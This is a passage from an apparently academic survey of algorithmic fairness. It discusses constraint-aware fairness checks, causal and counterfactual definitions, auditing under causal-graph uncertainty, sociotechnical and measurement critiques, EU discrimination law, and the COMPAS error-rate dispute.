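Changing one field in a record can produce a person who could not exist. Akash and colleagues found this problem in census data, where changing a married woman's sex to male might leave "wife" as the relationship to the household, and they added rules of thumb to exclude such cases. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that ignoring these constraints can produce both false alarms and false passes.

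Their first example uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no feature. Each employee's record has yes-or-no features for being male, being female and meeting their goals. Suppose a model gives a bonus to anyone who is male and met their goals, or who is female and met their goals. If a checker takes the record of a woman who met her goals and changes only the "female" feature to no, the bonus disappears and the checker reports discrimination. But the new record belongs to someone who is neither male nor female, which the example rules out. Among possible records, the model rewards everyone who met their goals and nobody else, so it is fair. PyFair avoids this error by requiring exactly one category to be true.

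The second example is a false pass. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months' parental leave, and an employer gives a bonus only to men. A woman who has taken the leave gets no bonus. To show that this decision is unfair, a checker would need a man with the same record, but no man can have taken the leave. The decision therefore has no counterexample, even though the employer denied her the bonus only because of her sex.

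In that example, a checker would still catch the employer by comparing a man and a woman who took no leave. Cooper and Bousdira also construct a case in which the whole model passes. A company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-timers who took it both before and after the birth. Company policy requires women who give birth to take both kinds of leave and forbids part-time men from taking both. Part-time fathers who took leave can therefore work from home, but part-time mothers cannot. No possible man and woman with the same record get different outcomes, so there is no violating pair.

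### Fairness by explanations

Cooper and Bousdira propose judging a decision by the reasons sufficient for it. An explanation is a set of facts about a person such that every possible person who shares those facts gets the same decision. It must contain no unnecessary facts, and no other explanation may cover all the same people and more. A decision is fair if at least one such explanation leaves out every protected feature.

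In the bonus example, "took three months' leave" is sufficient to explain why the woman got nothing, since everyone who took it is a woman and gets nothing. But "is a woman" is also sufficient and covers more people, so it replaces the first explanation. This leaves her sex as the only explanation, and the decision is unfair. In the home-working example, the only explanation for refusing a part-time mother who took leave is that she is a woman who works part-time.

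A whole model can be held to one of three standards. The weakest requires that no two possible people who differ only in protected features get different decisions. The next, existential fairness, requires every decision to have at least one fair explanation. The strictest, universal fairness, requires every explanation of every decision to be fair. The three standards are equivalent when no constraint links protected features to other features.

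The second and third standards differ for an adoption agency that approves a couple only if both partners are of the same race as the child. Suppose the protected feature is whether the partners are of the same race as each other. Every decision can be explained in terms of the child's race. But the agency also rejects every mixed-race couple, and "the partners are of different races" explains those rejections equally well, so the rule meets the second standard but not the third. Approving couples when at least one partner is of the same race as the child would meet both.

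### The cost of checking

Cooper and Bousdira prove that checking even the weakest standard is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is this model fair?" qualifies because one violating pair proves that the answer is no, and checking the pair takes two runs of the model. A "yes" answer may have no short proof. "Complete" means that, as with the #P-hard problems in the previous section, a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody knows of one.

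The proof turns a known hard problem into a fairness check. It starts with a logical formula and builds a model with one extra input, the protected attribute. The model always outputs yes when the attribute is 1, and outputs yes when the attribute is 0 only if the formula is true. This model is fair exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its inputs, and deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete for formulas written as a list of alternatives. This is a worst-case result, so a tool can still be fast on many real networks, as FairQuant was.

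Judging models by their explanations appears to be harder still. To confirm existential fairness, a checker must show that for every person there is an explanation, that everyone who shares it gets the same decision, and that every rival explanation fails for some reason. Each switch between "for every" and "there is" adds a layer of difficulty. The best upper limits known are four layers for existential fairness and three for universal fairness, compared with one for the simple check. Cooper and Bousdira concede that this makes their definitions hard to apply. But a single run of a standard logic solver is enough when no constraint links protected features to the others.

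Even a check that takes more computation depends on which features count as protected. In a variant of the bonus example, the employer denies the bonus to everyone who has taken three months' parental leave. Only women lose out, but the explanation "took leave" now covers everyone who gets nothing, and it doesn't mention sex. The rule passes all three standards if sex is the only protected feature, but fails if leave is protected as well.

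## The case for defining fairness by its causes

Whether parental leave should count as a protected feature depends on why only women take it. Neither comparing selection rates nor changing an attribute on a form can show the reason. Supporters of causal definitions point out that an accusation of discrimination is a claim about causes, such as that an employer rejected a woman *because* she is a woman. They argue that checking this claim requires a model of how sex affects the decision.

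The standard example used to argue for causal definitions of fairness is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, report that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments.

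In a simplified version, Department A admits 60% of its applicants and Department B admits 20%, whatever their sex. Of the men, 80% apply to A, compared with 20% of the women. The overall admission rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 52\% \text{ for men} \qquad 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 28\% \text{ for women}$$

The university fails demographic parity by 24 points but passes the attribute swap, since neither department looks at sex. Both results are correct, but they don't settle whether the university treated women unfairly. The numbers would be the same whether women preferred the subjects taught in B, which many people would see nothing wrong with, or A's staff discouraged them from applying, which most people would consider wrong.

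### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the admissions example, one arrow runs from sex to department and another from department to decision. A third arrow, from sex straight to the decision, would allow for departments that favour one sex. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing it, because an arrow means only that a direct effect is possible, while a missing arrow rules it out.

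A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a background term $U$, which covers everything the graph leaves out. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

Intervening to set a variable to some value differs from selecting people who already have that value. If equal numbers of men and women apply, 80% of the applicants to Department A are men. If the university instead assigned applicants to A by lottery, about half of those assigned would be men.

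### A counterfactual in three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use such models to ask what would have happened to a particular person. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and group $g$, every other group $g'$ and every decision $y$,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g}(U) = y \mid X=x, G=g) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U) = y \mid X=x, G=g)$$

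Here $\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U)$ is the decision this person would have received if an intervention had set their group to $g'$, with their background $U$ unchanged.

Suppose an employer selects anyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Members of group A have usually had coaching, which adds 8 points, so the score is $X = U + 8G$, where $G$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and $U$ is skill. An applicant from group B scores 57. The calculation has three steps:

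1. *Abduction* infers her background from her record: $U = 57 - 8 \times 0 = 57$.
2. *Action* sets $G$ to 1, as if she had belonged to group A.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything that depends on $G$. Her score becomes $57 + 8 = 65$, and the employer selects her.

The rule is counterfactually unfair, although the employer never looks at anyone's group. The attribute swap does not detect this because it leaves her score at 57.

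The employer could correct for coaching by selecting anyone for whom $X - 8G$ is at least 55. This rule is counterfactually fair, because the applicant's corrected score is 57 in either group. But it fails the attribute swap, because a raw score of 57 is now enough in group B but not in group A. Each rule therefore meets one definition and fails the other. Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this for a car insurer. In their linear model, people of one race drive red cars more often but have no more accidents. Pricing by colour alone is unfair to them, and adding race to the formula corrects this. In the United States, an employer could not use the corrected rule if the groups were races or sexes, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars adjusting employment-test scores by race or sex.

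The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 US law students and judged that race and sex influenced both available predictors, earlier grades and admission-test scores. So they tried two other methods. One estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable, and the other subtracted the average effects of race and sex, much as the employer subtracts coaching. Prediction error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 with only race and sex left out, but rose to 0.929 with the knowledge variable and 0.918 with the subtraction. The increase in error was modest, but the claim that these predictions are fair depends on the researchers' causal model being right.

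### Choosing which paths count

The admissions process is counterfactually unfair, because some women would have applied to Department A if they had been men. Someone who considers the choice of department legitimate needs a definition that treats the paths separately. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use three effects from earlier work. Let $g_0$ be women and $g_1$ men, and let $W$ stand for whatever lies on the path between sex and decision, here the department. Measured for women, the direct and indirect effects are

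$$DE = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{g_1, W_{g_0}}=1 \mid g_0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}_{g_0}=1 \mid g_0)$$

$$IE = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{g_0, W_{g_1}}=1 \mid g_0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}_{g_0}=1 \mid g_0)$$

The direct effect is how much women's admission rate would change if departments saw them as men but each woman still applied to the department she chose. Here it is zero. The indirect effect is how much the rate would change if departments still saw them as women but each applied to the department she would have chosen as a man. Their rate would rise from 28% to 52%, so the whole 24-point gap is indirect. If both departments admitted women at a rate 5 points lower than men's, the gap would be 29 points, with 5 direct and 24 indirect.

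The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the groups even if everyone's attribute were set to the same value:

$$SE = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{g_0}=1 \mid g_1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}_{g_0}=1 \mid g_0)$$

A person's ethnicity and credit score may be correlated because of common causes, such as the region where their family lives.

Path-specific fairness forbids effects only along the paths that someone has listed as unfair. The university passes if the list contains only the direct path and fails if it includes the path through department. VeriFair, the simulation-based verifier, can check a path-specific specification once someone supplies the causal model.

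Paths can also share a step. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which race affects educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared a student is for college. Opportunities also affect test scores separately, for instance through access to coaching. An admissions committee might accept the influence of preparation but not that of coaching. To isolate coaching, the calculation changes the student's race, recomputes their opportunities, and calculates a test score from the *changed* opportunities and the *actual* preparation. No experiment could give one student both the original and the changed opportunities, so the answer depends entirely on the equations.

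### What the data can settle

A causal quantity is identifiable if every model that fits both the graph and the data gives it the same value. But the graph itself is often in doubt. The earlier rule selects everyone from one postcode, where more of group A's applicants live than group B's. If the groups are religions, religion may affect postcode because landlords turn away members of group B, or postcode may affect religion because people adopt the religion of the neighbourhood where they grew up and still live.

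Both graphs fit the employer's records equally well. If religion affects postcode, changing an applicant's religion can change the decision, so the rule is counterfactually unfair. If postcode affects religion, changing the applicant's religion changes neither the postcode nor the decision, so the same rule is fair. More records of the same kind will never show which graph is correct, so the employer would need other evidence, such as when people moved or converted.

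Even a graph whose arrows are all correct may omit a hidden common cause. Suppose department A's reputation deters all but the strongest women, while average men still apply. If the department then admitted 60% of both groups, it would be holding women to a higher standard. The within-department comparison measures the direct effect only if no hidden factor, such as ability, influences both the choice of department and the admission decision.

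Claims about individuals are even harder to test. If an experiment could assign people to groups at birth, and half of each group later earned a certificate, two different models could fit the result. In the first, group makes no difference to anyone, while in the second, each person would earn the certificate in one group but not the other. A rule that selects certificate holders is counterfactually fair under the first model, but under the second, changing anyone's group would reverse the decision about them. Kusner and colleagues accept that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even experimental data, and call the untestable parts of a model conjectures.

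| Quantity | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | Records of groups and decisions |
| Whether the software responds to the attribute field | Repeated runs of the model, or a proof |
| Average direct and indirect effects | Records, a correct graph and no hidden common causes |
| What would have happened to one person | Structural equations, which data cannot fully confirm |

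### Audits that allow for uncertainty about the graph

Recent audits try to report how much the answer depends on these assumptions. In Rho and colleagues' method, an algorithm first looks for patterns of independence in the data and lists the causal graphs that could explain them. The auditor removes any implausible graphs. A program then draws thousands of complete causal models that match the records, calculates the fairness measure in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

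They applied this to COMPAS scores, allowing for hidden common causes. The resulting graph had no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS was counterfactually fair by construction. But the spurious effect was between 23 and 28 points, which could account for the entire 25-point gap in how often African-American and other defendants received a high score. Rho and colleagues argue that this should still count as unfair, because the score is an algorithm's output and the hidden causes might include factors such as postcode. For sex, the indirect effect could be anywhere from −6 to 17 points, so they could not determine its direction.

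In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) use many graphs instead of one. They resample the data, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every graph the algorithm cannot rule out. They calculate each person's counterfactual under every graph and report how much the results vary.

They trained three classifiers on the same court records to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race could affect a person's criminal record but not the reverse, and that there were no hidden common causes. Changing race to African-American reversed the prediction for 27% to 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, depending on the classifier. These classifiers are not COMPAS, so the two audits don't strictly contradict each other. But their conclusions differ on whether race has any causal influence in this data, largely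 because the audits treat hidden causes differently.

The reported intervals cover only the causal graphs that the auditor allowed. In a simulation by Valério and colleagues, changing the protected attribute reversed about 58% of one classifier's negative decisions. Forbidding the arrow from the attribute to one feature cut this to 0.4%, and the interval was still narrow enough to look reliable. Some restrictions are easy to defend, though. On US census data, the researchers found no clear discrimination until they ruled out absurd graphs, such as those in which marital status causes a person's sex. They then found with high confidence that women were treated unfairly.

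*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) also used census data, and three discovery algorithms left the direction of some arrows undetermined. When the researchers switched to a neighbouring graph, their results changed significantly. One response is to assume less. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses causal relations between clusters of variables and doesn't require the arrows inside each cluster. Plečko and Bareinboim's "standard fairness model" only requires the auditor to sort variables into those the protected attribute may influence and those it does not, although the basic version still assumes no hidden common causes between these sets.

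### What causal constraints can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that enforcing causal fairness can hurt the people it is meant to protect. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, where one racial group had fewer educational opportunities. For each causal definition they tested, some other policy admitted more students from that group and produced more graduates. They prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants under several of the definitions, including counterfactual fairness.

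In their example, counterfactual fairness allows only a lottery. The definition requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of all the people they might have been in the other group. Suppose the highest chance anyone has is 90%. For the applicant who has it, that average must also be 90%, so every chance in the average must be 90%, because none can be higher. If changing the applicant's race could have led to any test score, the average covers everyone in the other group, so they all have a 90% chance. The same reasoning in reverse gives everyone in the applicant's own group a 90% chance, whatever their score.

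The result does not hold if race shifts every score by the same amount. The employer's correction for coaching, with pass marks of 63 for group A and 55 for group B, is one such exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are unlikely in practice.

In their broader result, they judge policies by the number of graduates and the diversity of the class. Someone who thinks applicants have a right not to lose out because of their race might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) adds that the chance of graduating may itself reflect past disadvantage, and that we should not be fatalistic about it. It suggests using counterfactually fair scores to rank candidates who have already passed an initial screening. This answers the objection that causal fairness ignores outcomes, but a college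 that knows only applicants' race and test scores would still have to use a lottery.

Plečko and Bareinboim avoid the problem by using causal models to explain a gap before anyone decides what to forbid. They link direct effects to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact, where an employer can defend a practice as necessary to the business. In the admissions example, a court would learn that the entire 24-point gap arises through the choice of department, and could then consider whether that path is acceptable. Used this way, causal analysis measures disparities without requiring every effect to be zero.

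Another objection, that the causal machinery adds nothing, depends on extra assumptions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. This equivalence requires, notably, that no common cause links the attribute to the information the model uses, which is more plausible for sex than for religion. If postcode affects religion, for example, the postcode rule is counterfactually fair but selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Rho and colleagues' COMPAS result has the same pattern.

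### Whether sex is a single thing to change

All these calculations assume modularity, which means that one can alter a single causal link without changing anything else, including what the variables mean. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. They compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to treat them as effects of being Catholic, or to hold them fixed while measuring its effect.

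Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. The association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so an analyst cannot remove it and still be studying the same category. A committee that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, but it would not be discriminating in the usual sense, because earlobes have no bearing on social standing. If sex had no links to careers, subjects or expectations, it would be much like earlobes. They conclude that the line between direct and indirect effects has little moral basis. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, but give no procedure an auditor could use to test a model.

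Whether race and sex can be causes was already controversial when Kusner and colleagues proposed their definition. They argued that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for many specific changes, some of which researchers can make. For example, an experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. Tests that swap names in prompts to language models use the same idea. This defence works well for direct effects, because a researcher can alter the form that an admissions office sees. It works less well for effects that run through schooling or the choice of department, because no single change would turn a woman's history into a man's.

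An auditor therefore has to decide which change to imagine, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. If a woman applying to Department B had ticked "male" on the form, her chance of admission would still have been 20%. If she had been born male, she might have taken different subjects at school and applied to Department A, or never applied to the university.

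## The case that no formula captures fairness

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that an analyst can separate sex from its social meaning. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) similarly doubt that software can be separated from the institution that uses it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, they argue that fairness is a property of social systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that a program inside one of them cannot be fair by itself. Computer scientists make problems manageable by abstraction, which means drawing a boundary around one part and treating the rest as inputs and outputs. In fairness research the boundary usually surrounds the model and its data and leaves out the judge, manager or doctor who acts on the result. Two of these critics had earlier done such research themselves, helping to turn the four-fifths rule into a formal measure.

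### Five abstraction errors

Selbst and colleagues call the errors "traps". The *framing trap* is to check only a model's output when somebody else makes the decision. In many US courts, a program scores how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and a judge then chooses release, bail or detention. Suppose the program recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. The judge accepts all of these recommendations for group A, overrules one in four for group B, and releases nobody else. The release rates are then 70% for group A and 52.5% for group B. A proof that the program satisfies demographic parity would still be correct, but it would not cover the judge's decisions.

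The *portability trap* is reusing a method where its assumptions no longer hold. Selbst and colleagues contrast a tool that screens CVs with one used in court. Equal opportunity is a sensible check for the CV tool because a good candidate who is wrongly rejected loses her chance at the job, whereas wrongly passing a weak one just means an extra interview for the employer. In court, a "positive" is usually a high-risk defendant, so the same formula would compare how often the tool flags people in each group who do go on to reoffend. It would ignore those flagged by mistake, who may stay in jail as a result.

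The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of a concept. Failing the four-fifths rule, for example, starts a legal argument but doesn't settle it. Even if the employer's test is job-related, the applicant can reply that an equally effective, less discriminatory one was available. The reason for a decision also matters, since it is illegal to fire someone because of her race but legal to fire her for poor work, even though the outcome is the same.

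A tool can also change the behaviour it measures, which Selbst and colleagues call the *ripple effect trap*. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses that a high number counts against him has a reason to lie, and such lies make a score developed on honest answers unreliable.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must be a piece of technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could commission a fairer risk score. It could also release everyone charged with a nonviolent offence by default, an option that requires no score for those defendants and that comparing two models would never reveal.

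*Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, argues that engineers reduce fairness to the distribution of results and so hide the conditions that produce them. It reports that scholars in the humanities call for "ethical refusal", which means asking whether some technologies should be built at all. It also criticizes causal models, saying that algorithms framed that way carry existing inequities forward. This last criticism seems too sweeping, because a causal analysis like the one of the Berkeley admissions gap can show where an inequity arises without endorsing it.

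### Checking a model against faulty records

A fairness check needs numbers, and somebody has to decide what they represent. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that nobody can observe "risk of reoffending" or "teacher effectiveness" directly. Developers infer them from what they can observe, and the inference can be wrong. COMPAS, for example, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests as reoffending and misses every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest.

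Jacobs and Wallach borrow two tests from the social sciences. *Reliability* means that repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured hasn't changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change that reflects the scoring more than his teaching. *Validity* means that the measurement captures what it is supposed to, and a measurement can be perfectly reliable without being valid.

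Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, but the police detect 50% of offenders in group A and 80% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Share of offenders detected | 50% | 80% |
| Offenders on record | 150 (15%) | 240 (24%) |

A model that gives everyone in group A a score of 0.15 and everyone in group B a score of 0.24 is perfectly calibrated to these records. But the true risk is 0.30 in both groups, so the model underestimates risk for both, and by more for group A. Any cut-off between the two scores would flag all of group B and nobody in group A.

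A more detailed model would have the same fault. If detection is equally likely for every offender within a group, a score of 0.24 that is calibrated to the records means a true risk of 48% in group A and 30% in group B.

The records can also make a good model look unfair. A model that flags exactly the 300 real offenders in each group would fail predictive parity, because according to the records only 50% of the people it flags in group A are offenders, compared with 80% in group B. It would also fail equalized odds, because it would appear to flag 150 of 850 innocent people in group A (18%) and 60 of 760 in group B (8%).

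More data of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figures. Comparing the model with a second tool that also relies on arrests does not help either. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two such tools gives a false sense of security. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as anonymous surveys that ask people about their own offending.

Jacobs and Wallach then apply the argument to fairness itself, which they call an "essentially contested" concept because people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness is, not just how to measure it. ProPublica wanted error rates to be equal for black and white defendants, while Northpointe wanted a given score to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for both. No system like COMPAS can do both when the two groups reoffend at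 different rates. Jacobs and Wallach object that expressing this choice of values as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework outside risk scoring, to question the use of language models as judges of generated text.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-documented case of a faulty measurement comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that picks patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get, including the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White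 patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores were fair when judged by costs but not when judged by illness. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

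The two results are consistent because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference is $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

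To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual illness, which the program would have had to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

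Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the ones with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The model's other inputs and its training procedure stayed the same.

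### Why European courts avoid a fixed threshold

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, examined European Union discrimination cases and found that judges deliberately avoid setting a numerical standard for discrimination. EU law forbids *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The courts decide case by case who belongs to the group, whom to compare it with, how large the disadvantage must be and what evidence counts. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality".

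The European Court of Justice usually describes an unlawful disparity in words such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. When it does cite percentages, they vary. In one case it was enough that women made up 80% of those affected, and in others the figure was between 87% and 89%. An adviser to the court thought that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has lasted for years.

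A share of this kind is also hard to interpret alone. If 80% of a workforce are women, a rule that affects everyone equally will affect a group that is 80% female. In *Seymour-Smith*, the court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and of women who could satisfy the rule. The case concerned a British requirement that employees work two years before they could claim unfair dismissal, which 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The court considered the difference too small to show discrimination. The ratio of the two rates, 0.89, would pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women failed the requirement, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded.

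The court sometimes needs no statistics. When a German state gave hiring preference to people who had done military service, the court held that this plainly disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve. In another case, it rejected figures for part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. A program with a fixed formula would have to anticipate all such judgments. Wachter and colleagues argue that a developer who writes a threshold into code makes a decision that belongs to judges.

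They admit that flexibility lets a company choose whichever test makes its system look best. For example, the company might split the disadvantaged group into subgroups so small that none shows a significant disadvantage.

Their remedy is itself a statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*. It compares the make-up of people who got the good outcome with that of people who did not, within categories that a court accepts as legitimate. In the simplified Berkeley example, it would show no disparity if a court accepted department as such a category. The statistic measures the disparity, and the judge decides whether it is unfair.

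### What a written specification can still do

People who favour formal definitions can accept much of this and still defend them. Their first argument is that a specification puts the disputed assumption where others can find it. Obermeyer and colleagues used a form of calibration that compares average outcomes at the same score $R$:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The equation roughly holds when $Y$ is cost but fails when $Y$ is illness. The dispute is entirely about what $Y$ means, and that would have been much harder to identify if the manufacturer had only promised to treat patients fairly. Jacobs and Wallach likewise ask developers to state their assumptions and test them.

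But stating an assumption doesn't test it. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs. In policing, arrest records are often the only data, and a specification that explicitly names arrest as the outcome will still pass the wrong model. The certificates of Ehyaei and colleagues have the same limitation, because they cover nearby populations but treat recorded outcomes as reliable.

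The second argument is that a formula can disprove a claim of fairness even if it can never prove one. This argument is strongest for the attribute swap, where one violating pair is enough to disprove the claim and nobody needs to know who was really qualified. It is weaker for criteria that use outcomes, because faulty records can also make a good model fail, as happened with the model that flagged exactly the real offenders.

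Third, a specification binds its author. A company that publishes its criterion and tolerance before the test can't switch to a more lenient measure after seeing the results. This partly addresses Wachter and colleagues' worry about companies choosing their own tests, but it doesn't help if the company chose a lenient criterion in the first place. Selbst and colleagues object partly to this binding, because ideas of fairness change through politics and code does not change with them. Making the specification public and open to revision, as Dwork and colleagues wanted for their measure of similarity, would reduce that problem.

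These arguments deal with some of the five traps better than others. The framing trap is mainly a problem for proofs about a model, since a test of the final decisions already includes the judge's effect on them. A verifier could add a model of how often judges overrule the score, though that model may be wrong. A certificate that names its population and purpose also clearly warns buyers against using the system elsewhere, if they read it.

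Better definitions can repair some failures of formalism. Cooper and Bousdira's 2026 work on parental leave began with cases that the attribute-swap test gets wrong and replaced the test with a definition that handles them. But no definition can settle which idea of fairness a court or an employer ought to hold. Monitoring can detect a ripple effect if it changes the figures, but not if judges gradually come to care more about predicted danger than about rehabilitation.

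Many critics would keep the mathematics but give it a smaller role. Selbst and colleagues say that researchers can avoid the formalism trap without rejecting mathematics, and may go ahead if they spell out the limits of their work. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) holds that a formal measure can be adequate, depending on the state of the surrounding system. De Troya and colleagues (2025) add that some abstraction is inevitable when different disciplines share information, even though it can remove nuance that matters for social problems.

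The formal camp has no answer to the solutionism trap, because a specification presupposes a model to check. But refusing to build a model leaves the decision with people, and Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that probation officers' recommendations and judges' decisions can also be biased. They therefore want researchers to compare a proposed risk score with the existing human process and with policies that need no score before anyone starts work on the model.

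## Can one model satisfy several fairness definitions?

ProPublica and Northpointe judged COMPAS by different definitions of fairness. Soon after their dispute began, researchers proved that no program can satisfy both definitions, except in two unusual situations.

### Two correct accounts of COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and looked up who was arrested again within two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

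| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher-risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low-risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher-risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low-risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
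| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Share of the higher-risk who reoffended | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Northpointe based its reply on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. The gap between 63% and 59% is just short of significance at the 5% level. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also reports that a separate group of researchers had found the scores calibrated.

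*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the last row of the table but has little effect on the error rates, so it doesn't settle the dispute in either side's favor. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap between black and white defendants either. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

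### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that these figures depend on each other. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. If the false negative rate is $FNR$, the number of true positives is

$$TP = pN(1 - FNR)$$

The positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct, or $TP/(TP+FP)$. Rearranging gives the number of false positives:

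$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

Dividing this by the $(1-p)N$ people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends on nothing but the base rate. The employer's model in the first section has a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. The base rates are 50% and 20%, so the false positive rates must be

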